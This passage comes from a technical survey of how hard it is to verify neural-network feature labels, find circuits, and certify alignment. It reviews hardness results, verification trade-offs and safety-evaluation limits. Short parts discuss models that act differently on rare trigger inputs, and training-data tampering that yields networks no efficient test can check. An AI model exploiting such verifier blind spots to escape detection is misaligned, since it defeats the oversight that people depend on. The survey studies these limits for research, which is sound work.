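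The exponent d makes this method impractical for more than a handful of inputs. A better algorithm might take 2^d × N³ steps, so adding an input would only double the running time. Under standard assumptions, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, rule out improvements of this kind for a range of ReLU verification problems. They conclude that enumerating the regions is "basically best possible" with respect to the number of inputs.

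Froese and colleagues see no general way around this. Avoiding it would require assumptions about the network that keep the regions few and easy to list, or an architecture or training method designed for verification. Limiting the number of ReLUs also works in principle because, as Sälzer and Lange note, a fixed number of ReLUs leaves only a fixed number of patterns to try. But interpretability researchers usually study features in networks with thousands of inputs and even more neurons.

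### Sigmoid and tanh neurons

Guessing on/off patterns depends on the ReLU consisting of two straight pieces. Many networks instead use smooth functions that contain the exponential function, such as the sigmoid σ(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ) or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). It is unknown whether checking a label is decidable for these functions in exact arithmetic.

Isac and colleagues connect this to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether a statement about real numbers is true, if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical words such as "for all". He asked whether such an algorithm exists when statements may also contain the exponential function, and the question is still open.

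If it exists, it can check labels on sigmoid networks, because we can describe the network as a statement about real numbers in which each y = σ(t) becomes (eᵗ + 1) × y = eᵗ. The same method works for tanh.

Isac and colleagues also proved the reverse, but only for networks that may contain a less common function in addition to sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. This function is NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

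σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to ln(1/2) = −0.693. A network cannot compute the inverse functions directly, but the verifier searches over all inputs, so we can require an input a with σ(a) = 1/2. Logarithms then give multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and an earlier theorem about a restricted exponential function leads from there to Tarski's problem. If some verifier always halted with the right answer on these networks, the answer to Tarski's question would be yes.

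A verifier for networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU neurons is not known to yield Tarski's algorithm, so such a verifier might exist even if Tarski's algorithm is impossible. *Verisig* (2018) showed that verifying sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer is decidable under mild assumptions about their weights.

The open question concerns activations that come arbitrarily close to the threshold. If the verifier may treat a feature as firing when its activation is within some ε of the threshold, the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks too, and Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete. The ReLU problem also remains hard with a small tolerance. In the 3-SAT construction, the largest value of A is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, so estimating this value to within 0.4 would solve 3-SAT.

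### Rounded arithmetic

Deployed networks round their numbers, which removes Tarski's problem because there are only finitely many inputs. But because of rounding, a proof about the ideal network may not apply to the deployed one. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes an experiment in which Jia and Rinard exploited small rounding errors to find adversarial inputs for a network, even though a verifier had proved its ideal version robust.

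Quantized networks save time and energy by using whole numbers of perhaps 4 to 8 bits. After each weighted sum, they round the result down and cap it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying these networks is PSPACE-hard, while verifying ideal ReLU networks is NP-complete, and conclude that quantized networks are harder to verify.

The reduction uses formulas with "for all" and "there is", such as "for all x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from x₁", where each variable is 0 or 1. This formula is true because x₂ can be the opposite of x₁. Over the cases x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, in that order, the values of x₁ form the two-bit number 01 and the right choices for x₂ form 10. These numbers differ in every bit, so the formula holds in both cases. With k variables under "for all", there are 2^k cases, and one 2^k-bit number can record the choice for each case. The verifier has to find such a number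 as an input to the network.

This needs numbers with exponentially many bits, and the instance stays small only because it states the number of bits in binary. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, a counterexample takes at most 8 bits per input and running the network on it takes polynomial time, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP again. Henzinger and colleagues note that the reduction from 3-SAT carries over, so the problem is also NP-hard. Checking a label is therefore coNP-complete for the 8-bit networks that companies use, as it is for ideal ReLU networks.

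The theorem also allows conditions that compare numbers bit by bit, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that typical specifications don't need these. Their result may still help explain why verifiers for quantized networks have been slower in practice. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a step function with up to 2^k steps for k-bit numbers, which linear programming handles inefficiently.

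### Uncertain weights

Quantization also replaces each weight with a nearby one. To ensure that a label survives any reasonable rounding, one might require it to remain true for all weights within some tolerance of the original ones. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that deciding whether a violation is possible then becomes complete for the class ∃ℝ, meaning that it is equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs and for arbitrarily small tolerances, because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other, which makes the problem nonlinear.

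Random changes to the weights don't seem to make the original problem easier either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that a little noise does not eliminate the hard networks, and the 3-SAT construction suggests why. If the threshold for A is 1/2 instead of 0, the largest activation is always 1/2 away from it, so small enough errors in the weights cannot change whether the feature ever fires.

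## Finding the neuron or circuit for a concept

Researchers often start with a concept or behaviour, rather than with a feature whose label they want to check, and look for the part of the network responsible for it, which they call a circuit. They hope that any one capability depends mostly on a small subnetwork, so that they can learn how a model recognises bridges, for example, without studying every neuron.

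*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) states many versions of this search as exact problems about ReLU networks and analyses their complexity. Most of these problems are intractable, and solving the few easy ones establishes less than one might expect.

### Kinds of circuit

A circuit consists of some of a network's neurons and the connections between them. To test a circuit, a researcher removes all the other neurons by setting their activations to zero, then runs what is left. The input and output neurons always stay, so the examples below mention only the neurons in between.

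Suppose three neurons a, b and c all have activation 1 on a certain photo. The output neuron computes a + b − c and outputs "bridge" if the total is above zero. Here the total is 1, so the output is "bridge".

- A sufficient circuit gives the same answer as the whole network. {a}, {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} are sufficient, but {a, c} is not, because its total is 0.
- A minimal sufficient circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. Only {a} and {b} are minimal.
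- A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. {a, b} is necessary, but neither a nor b is necessary alone.
- A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and comes with one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's answer. {a, b, c} is quasi-minimal with breaking point a, because {b, c} has a total of 0.

Removing more neurons can restore a lost answer. The network stops outputting "bridge" when a is removed, but outputs it again when c is removed too. A search therefore can't rule out the smaller circuits inside a circuit just because the larger one fails.

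Each query has a local version, which covers one input or a finite set of known inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

A search can be fast even when the number of candidates is exponential. For example, there are exponentially many ways to connect a set of towns with cables, but a fast algorithm finds the cheapest. A network with N neurons has 2^N sets of neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues use the clique problem to show that no fast algorithm exists for finding circuits among them unless P = NP. The clique problem is to decide, given a list of party guests and who knows whom, whether there are k guests who all know each other.

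For k = 3, the network has a single input, which is 0 or 1. Each guest has a neuron that copies the input, and each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that is active only if both guests' neurons are active. The output neuron returns yes if at least three pair neurons are active. If the party has at least three pairs of acquaintances, the whole network returns yes on input 1.

Suppose the query asks for a sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons. Two of these are the input and output neurons, and the circuit needs three pair neurons to output yes. That leaves at most three guest neurons, and three guests can form three pairs only if they all know each other. The circuit therefore exists exactly when the party has such a trio. On input 0, every circuit outputs no, as the network does, so the global query is NP-hard too.

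This network has only four layers, and all its weights are 0 or 1, so the search can be hard even in a shallow network. Having few inputs doesn't make the search easy either, though it does make checking a label feasible. Checking a label on this network takes only two runs, one for each input, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the neurons.

Looking only for very small circuits also doesn't help enough. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.4 × 10^19 sets of eight neurons, which is too many to try. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can find a circuit of u neurons in a running time like 2^u × N³, where the network's size N would matter much less. This holds even if a faster-growing function replaces 2^u, and even if the depth, weights and biases are small as well.

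Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and schemes that can get within whatever percentage of it one chooses. They also rule out algorithms that may fail on a small fraction of instances or with a small probability, although this result rests on further conjectures. It might still be feasible to find a sufficient circuit at most twice as large as the smallest. For necessary circuits, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size within any fixed factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

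### Circuits that must work on every input

A global query is hard because one has to find the circuit and then check it on every input. In the 3-SAT construction from the last section, removing neuron A from feature B leaves a circuit that fires on the same images as B if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so even a correct guess can be hard to confirm.

Problems of the form "is there a circuit such that for all inputs …?" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step. Π₂ᵖ is the corresponding class for problems in which "for all" comes before "there is". Both classes contain NP and coNP and lie within PSPACE.

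The table lists the main results. Except for the last two queries and the count, the number of neurons has a given limit.

| Query | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find neurons that change the answer when held at a fixed value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
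| Find neurons that produce another input's answer when given its activations | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find a necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Decide whether the answer survives every small removal | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial time | open |
| Find gnostic neurons | polynomial time | open |

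The difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ matters in practice because an NP-complete query translates into a single logical formula of moderate size, and solvers often work well on such formulas even though the worst case is hard. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete query has no such translation unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits match a model on a test dataset but fail elsewhere. This can happen with any finite test, even when the search is easy. Their result implies that fixing the problem by replacing the local query with the global one would take a lot of computation.

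The survival query is still practical to answer when there are only a few candidate neurons. With 20 candidates, testing every combination on a given input takes about a million runs. Testing them on all inputs is practical only if the number of possible inputs is also small.

Barceló and colleagues found a similar pattern for queries about inputs. For ReLU networks, checking a proposed sufficient reason (a set of input values that guarantees the network's answer) is coNP-complete, but finding one with at most k values is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding the smallest change to an input that would change the answer is NP-complete for these networks. For a single neuron, both finding problems take polynomial time. The researchers also showed that some of these queries get harder with depth, which they read as evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable. The party network suggests that this advantage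 doesn't extend to finding circuits.

### Gnostic neurons

Finding gnostic neurons is the query closest to labelling a feature, and it is one of the computationally easy ones. A gnostic neuron, or "grandmother neuron" in neuroscience, responds to one particular concept. Given a network, a set X of inputs with the concept, a set Y of inputs without it, a threshold t and a number k, the task is to find at least k neurons whose activations are at least t on every input in X and below t on every input in Y.

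One can find the neurons for a concept by running the network on all the examples and keeping the neurons that pass the test. With 1,000 texts about bridges, 1,000 other texts and 100,000 neurons, this takes 2,000 runs and 200 million comparisons. The test could also require that silencing the neuron changes the model's answer on given inputs, which only adds runs.

If a neuron passes, its label is correct under reading (c), that the feature fires if and only if the concept is present, but only on the texts in X and Y. The query is easy because it covers only those texts. If Y contains no text about dentistry, a neuron that also fires on dental bridges can pass. A larger Y could reveal this error, but other errors are harder to find. Suppose the formula behind the feature B has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment. Then B disagrees with its label, "the last pixel is brighter than one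 half", on only one of the 2^100 black and white patterns of the other pixels, so it would pass on practically any set of examples.

Small sets also let neurons pass by luck. A neuron that fired at random on half of all inputs would pass a test with ten examples of each kind about one time in a million, so a network with several million such neurons would contain a few that passed. A hundred examples of each kind would eliminate them.

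Luck is a much more serious problem for directions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and none of the activation vectors for the 2,000 texts is a weighted sum of the others. Then however the texts are divided into two groups, even by coin toss, some direction separates the groups perfectly. So finding a direction that separates bridge texts from other texts shows nothing unless the direction also separates new texts.

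The query can also be too strict, because a single wrongly annotated text in X is enough to rule out the neuron the researchers were looking for.

Adolfi and colleagues leave the complexity of the global version open. With an exact concept function, one could check the label against each neuron in turn. This would take at most one check per neuron, but each would be the coNP-complete check from the last section.

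### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit

Binary search makes quasi-minimal circuits easy to find. The search takes the neurons in any order and considers the networks left after removing the first neuron, the first two, the first three and so on. The full network gives the original answer, and the empty network does not. The search tests the network halfway between them. If this network still gives the original answer, the search continues between it and the empty network; otherwise, the search continues between it and the full network. Each test halves the range while keeping a working network at one end and a failing one at the other.

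The binary search ends with a working network and a failing one that differ by a single neuron. The working network is the circuit, and that neuron is its breaking point, meaning the circuit fails without it. The search takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million. The networks between the two starting points may switch repeatedly between working and failing, but the search only needs to find one switch, and there must be at least one because one starting network works and the other fails.

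The result depends on the order. In the photo example, the order a, b, c returns the whole network with breaking point a. But b alone is sufficient for "bridge", so "bridge" does not depend on a. The order c, a, b returns {b}, a minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the network's weights or gradients to choose an order that tends to give smaller circuits.

The researcher gets one neuron whose removal is certain to change this circuit's answer on the given inputs. That may be useful for controlling the circuit, but it is a weak explanation because every other neuron in the circuit could be superfluous.

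Some popular methods may not deliver much more than this. An algorithm by Conmy and co-authors goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if the output barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve the NP-hard queries in general unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it often produces interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would also explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary neurons and vary with the settings. In the photo example, one pass in the order a, b, c leaves {a, b}, while the order c, a, b leaves {b}. (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, from 2026, aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.)

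### Many explanations for one network

Real networks may be easier to search than the worst case, for example because they contain many redundant circuits. But then the search can return any of several circuits, each of which explains the behaviour differently.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Eighty-five of its circuits reproduced its answers perfectly.

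The next step was to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation to every neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. The neuron computes "x₁ or x₂" if activations above 0.5 count as "true", but "x₁ and x₂" if the threshold is 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues accept an interpretation only if each neuron's truth value follows from the truth values of the neurons before it. For example, if a second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are 1, then the first neuron minus twice the second is XOR. We can interpret the first neuron as "or" and the second as "and", because XOR means "or, but not and". We can't interpret both as "and", because both would then be false for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different outputs.

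Even with this requirement, the 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a logical formula and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. They tested each match with a version of the interchange intervention that Huang and colleagues used for neuron labels. They tried two of the 56 limited-depth formulas for XOR on this network and found 159 ways to match them to its neurons, all with perfect scores. Since both formulas had perfect matches, the test does not show which one the network "really" uses.

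The number of perfect circuits overstates the disagreement, because a perfect circuit may contain unnecessary neurons. The photo example has four perfect circuits, but only two are minimal. This objection doesn't apply to the two different formulas with perfect scores. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement either, since XOR has only four inputs apart from any added noise.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow them to one.

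### Larger models

Counting every circuit is impossible in larger networks, but researchers can still look for several that do the same thing. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using two layers of 128 neurons followed by some much smaller layers. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output on the training images. Combining any of these with the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

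*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds that defensible choices in the analysis affect which circuit is found, but its circuits were not interchangeable in function. The papers therefore disagree about whether the alternative circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism.

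The choice of intervention may explain part of the variation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their activations with values from other inputs, even for the same neurons. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the XOR results may overstate the problem for high-confidence answers.

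Networks that behave identically can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to 100% accuracy at tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A set counted as carrying the answer if interchange interventions on it succeeded more than 90% of the time. A circuit found in one model is thus weak evidence about another model that behaves the same way.

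Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. One description of a car engine may mention pistons and another only fuel and motion, and both can be right. The XOR formulas are more serious because they have the same level of detail but imply different intermediate steps.

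The label of a given feature is still unambiguous. Once the neuron and the threshold are fixed, the feature fires on a definite set of inputs, so "x₁ or x₂" is right at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 1.5. The ambiguity is in the claim that a certain neuron or circuit is where the network represents a concept. Méloux and colleagues note that this ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model's behaviour, since several explanations can serve equally well. It matters to someone who wants to know which intermediate concepts the model uses, because a perfect score for one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

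## What the hardness results rule out

The hardness results for checking labels all rule out a verifier that is sound and complete for every network in a class and runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. For ReLU networks, this assumes that P ≠ NP. For the fixed-precision transformers that can contain huge counters, it needs no assumption, because EXPSPACE is provably larger than P. For the classes where checking is undecidable, no verifier that always halts can be sound and complete, however slow it is.

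This does not rule out a verifier that has all three properties on the networks people actually train, or verifiers that have any two of the properties on every network.

### Giving up one property

For the earlier image feature B(x, z) = A(x) + ReLU(2z − 1), the label "the last pixel is brighter than one half" is true exactly when the formula encoded in A is unsatisfiable.

A verifier can solve a linear program for every on/off pattern of the neurons. This always gives the right answer but may take exponential time.

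One verifier that gives up completeness approves the label only if the connection from A to B has weight zero, so that B computes ReLU(2z − 1). It reads the weights once and never approves a false label. But if A encodes the formula with all eight clauses, which no assignment satisfies, the verifier rejects the label even though A is always zero and the label is true.

A verifier that gives up soundness can run the network on 1,000 random black-and-white images whose last pixel is black and approve the label if B never fires. It is fast and never rejects a true label, but it will almost certainly approve a false one if the formula has 100 variables and only one satisfying assignment.

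Someone who relies on a label for safety would usually rather give up completeness than soundness, since wrongly rejecting a label does less harm than wrongly approving one. Someone sorting through 100,000 features for promising labels may prefer to give up soundness.

### The trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal bases a general argument about AI alignment on this trade-off. Agarwal gives a system a score between 0 and 1 for how well it behaves as people intend, and counts it as aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ. Reading (d) of a label, that the feature and the concept usually agree, has the same form, with the probability of agreement as the score and δ as the tolerance.

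The semantic barrier, one of two that the preprint names, is that checking a property over all inputs is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for networks that can simulate any Turing machine. Agarwal accepts that only the NP-hardness applies to deployed language models, because their context and precision are limited. The preprint claims these results for every non-trivial property, which is too broad for ReLU networks, since running the network once is enough to check a property such as "outputs 1 on the all-black image".

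The statistical barrier is that a fast verifier has time to try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier must then either approve both, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete. Agarwal concludes that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three.

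The preprint's running example has one parameter θ and one input x, both between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of inputs on which the output is 1, which is 1 − θ. With δ = 0.05, a system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05.

Suppose a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Every system with θ below 0.1 outputs 1 on all nine, so the verifier can't tell these systems apart. Those with θ between 0.05 and 0.1 are misaligned, so a sound verifier has to reject them all, including the aligned systems with θ from 0 to 0.05. No other systems are aligned in this example, so the verifier never approves anything.

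In general, n inputs divide the line into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that interval, a sound verifier rejects aligned systems over a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

### A verifier that reads the parameter

A verifier that can read θ approves the system if θ is at most 0.05, without trying any inputs. This comparison is sound, complete and fast for every system in the example.

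Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system itself and measure the verifier's running time against the size of the parameters. But the proof of the statistical barrier assumes that two systems with the same outputs on the chosen inputs must get the same verdict, which is true only if the verifier has access only to those outputs.

The claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP also implies that the barrier can't apply to every verifier. If P = NP, then coNP = P as well, so a sound and complete verifier could check labels on ReLU networks in polynomial time under readings (a), (b) and (c).

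Even a verifier that only tries inputs can do much better than the nine queries suggest. The bound of 1/(2(n + 1)) comes from placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs, so the verifier chooses them without knowing what counts as aligned. A verifier that knows the boundary is 0.05 can try only x = 0.05. The output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the only error left is that the verifier must reject the aligned system with θ = 0.05. If the computer stores θ to four decimal places, trying x = 0.0501 instead removes this error.

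Agarwal also tests a verifier on a trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The claim to verify is that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier uses interval bounds, a method that calculates a range that must contain each neuron's activation from the network's weights. It proved the claim for boxes covering up to 49% of the input region but not for the whole region. Agarwal sees this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts, but the barrier's proof does not apply to a verifier that uses the weights.

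The claim may also be false for the region as a whole, since the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, and a verifier is not incomplete because it fails to approve a false claim. An exact check would have been easy, because 32 neurons in one layer with two inputs divide the input plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions, and a computer can quickly solve a linear program for each.

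Agarwal's practical advice does not depend on the faulty proof. A safety claim should specify which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and error rate it covers, and what it leaves out. Applying this advice takes care because Agarwal classifies benchmark results and similar scores as complete and fast, but they are complete only in the sense that every system with a good enough score passes. An aligned system can still score badly, so such a test may be neither sound nor complete.

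### When a verifier sees only outputs

The statistical barrier applies to black-box verifiers, which can choose inputs and observe outputs but, unlike white-box verifiers, cannot read the weights.

Suppose a feature depends on n pixels, each black or white, and its label implies that it never fires. A black-box verifier that has tried all but one of the 2^n images can't rule out that the feature fires on the last one. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) notes that this black-box problem takes time proportional to 2^n even for randomised methods, and to 2^(n/2) for quantum computers. These bounds hold whether or not P = NP.

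Black-box verification stays hard even with help from someone who knows the network. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* points out that no message of polynomial length could convince a black-box verifier that a function is zero everywhere. A verifier that can read the network's weights can sometimes confirm this from a few of them.

If the verifier has a circuit of logic gates that computes the function, the problem becomes Circuit-SAT, an NP-complete problem related to 3-SAT. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that nobody has proved a non-trivial lower bound for it. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers believe that Circuit-SAT takes exponential time too. If they are right, reading the circuit gives no decisive advantage in the worst case.

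Barak and co-authors proposed a general version of this belief, the Black-Box Hypothesis. Under this conjecture, if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide a property of functions by reading their circuits, another can decide it using only queries to the function and an upper bound on the circuit's size. Proving the hypothesis would also prove P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false if and only if Circuit-SAT is easy, and show that certain kinds of counterexample would give surprisingly small circuits for solving Circuit-SAT.

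The hypothesis applies only when an algorithm must decide a property for every circuit. Barak and co-authors showed, under a standard assumption, that a version limited to a special family of circuits is false. Reading the weights may therefore help a great deal with trained networks, even if it doesn't help in the worst case.

Testers usually care less about a single hidden input than about how often a system will fail in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves differently on certain trigger inputs, such as a self-driving car in snow. Triggers have probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use, and L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. For any way of estimating the average loss in use from m random tests, there is a model for which the expected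 error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose one test drive in a million takes place in snow, but half of all drives in use do, and L = 1. After 100,000 test drives, the probability that none took place in snow is still about 0.90, and the bound is 0.11.

Testers who choose their inputs can try snow deliberately. Srivastava's bound for them is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0000002 in this example. The bound is so small because the proof scatters the triggers at random, which makes them, on average, as rare in use as in testing. It therefore gives little reason to doubt well-chosen tests. Srivastava also finds that white-box evaluators can do much better. But these evaluators may also sample inputs from actual use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading the weights.

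### Semantic self-verification

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) studies whether an AI system can verify that it has interpreted its rules correctly, and proves that a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the meaning of words, so the result could seem to apply directly to labels.

An instance consists of ambiguous terms with two senses each, and constraints on which senses can go together. In Young's example, a system has to be helpful, honest and protective of privacy:

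- "Helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

A system that does what users request has to record conversations, because it needs the conversation history. A system that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests, because users may not want to hear the correction. The problem is to decide whether any combination of senses satisfies all the constraints, and here five of the eight do.

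Young proves hardness by turning each variable of a 3-SAT formula into a term, its two truth values into the term's senses, and each clause into a constraint. The resulting problem is 3-SAT with its parts renamed, and its instances contain no network, inputs or activations. The theorem therefore doesn't show that it is hard to find out how a system interprets its rules. A system could find a consistent choice of senses and still act on a different one.

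A consistent choice may also differ from what the author of the rules meant. Young therefore suggests the stricter problem of deciding whether all consistent choices agree on the terms that matter for safety. Even if they do, they may agree on a sense the author did not intend.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary labels. "Mentions a bridge" has one seriously ambiguous word, and even ten words with two senses each have only 1,024 combinations. Choosing the senses only defines the concept function, and someone still has to compare that function with the feature. The result might matter for a long set of rules in which many terms constrain one another, but this also depends on how the constraints are structured. Each constraint in the example links only two terms, so the example is an instance of 2-SAT, an easier problem. Young recommends writing rules with few interdependencies to keep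 them easy to check.

Young also proposes judging a system by its response time, arguing that a fast answer to a question about complex rules can't come from complete verification. This does not follow from NP-completeness, which sets no minimum time for any particular instance. A computer can check the eight combinations in the example almost instantly.

### The worst case and trained networks

One objection to all of these results is that practical cases may be much easier than the worst case. Young replies that safety depends on the worst case because attackers search for inputs on which verification fails, just as they look for prompts that make a language model break its rules.

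This reply is weak because the hardness results concern the worst network, not the worst input. A label that matters for safety should hold on the worst input, since an attacker can choose the input, but an attacker who only writes prompts can't choose the network. The reply is stronger if the attacker trains the network or tampers with its training data, because cryptographic assumptions imply that some networks have properties that no efficient test can detect.

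Ordinary training isn't meant to produce networks that are hard to check, and any regular structure it produces can make checking easier. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Its bottom half is a copy of the top half with AND and OR swapped and every input negated, so the two halves always give opposite answers. The last gate combines them with an OR, so the output is always TRUE. A similar circuit with 100 inputs would have 2^100 combinations, but one could still prove that its output is always TRUE by comparing the two halves gate by gate.

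Gross, Agrawal, Chan and co-authors looked for structure of this kind in a small trained transformer and used it to prove lower bounds on the transformer's accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. The shortest proof only establishes that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that used more of the network's structure fell between these extremes and gave better bounds for their length.

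ARC nevertheless considers proofs unworkable for large networks in the long term. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network could interact, including interactions that have no real effect on the behaviour in question, and this weakens the final bound. It is also hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. The digits of π look random, for example, but nobody has proved that each digit occurs equally often. By this argument, a trained network could be hard to verify even if it contains nothing like an encoded 3-SAT formula.

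ARC proposes assuming there is no pattern until someone finds one. For π, this gives an estimate of one zero in every ten digits. ARC applied the same approach to the small transformer and got estimates much closer to its true accuracy than the proven lower bounds. Such estimates are not sound, because a pattern nobody has noticed could make them wrong.

The main problem for optimists about verification is that nobody has shown which trained networks are easy to check. Checking can be easy when a network has few inputs, but language models have many, and even shallow networks with simple weights can be hard to check. Programs like the one by Katz and colleagues have verified claims about some trained networks, but these results provide no rule for predicting which other networks are feasible to check.

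### Provable AI safety

Some researchers want developers to prove that AI systems are safe before using them. Developers could avoid the hardness of verifying weights by proving something about ordinary software instead. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and writes it as a Python program. The researchers then use the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. This proof applies to the original network only if the network and the program always agree, which is another claim about all inputs. But developers could use the program instead of the network.

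The speaker calls the case a toy example and also argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is already illegal to sell drugs without them.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also concentrates on software and mathematical models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* argues that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it, and proposes closing this gap by using AI for the verification as well. Hardness results for arbitrary networks are less of an obstacle here, because the AI can write each program in a form that is easy to verify.

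In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but doubts that it can make AI safe. He argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools, and that proofs are irrelevant to the deployed model if they treat its rounded numbers as exact. Rounding is a serious problem for many proofs, but not for verifiers that account for it, such as those Henzinger and colleagues studied.

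His other main objection is that a proof of safety in the real world needs a model of that world, and someone has to show that the model is accurate. He gives the example of a proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such proofs.

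These objections would remain even if P = NP and every network were easy to check. For labels, they correspond to the specification problem.

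## Proofs over restricted sets of inputs

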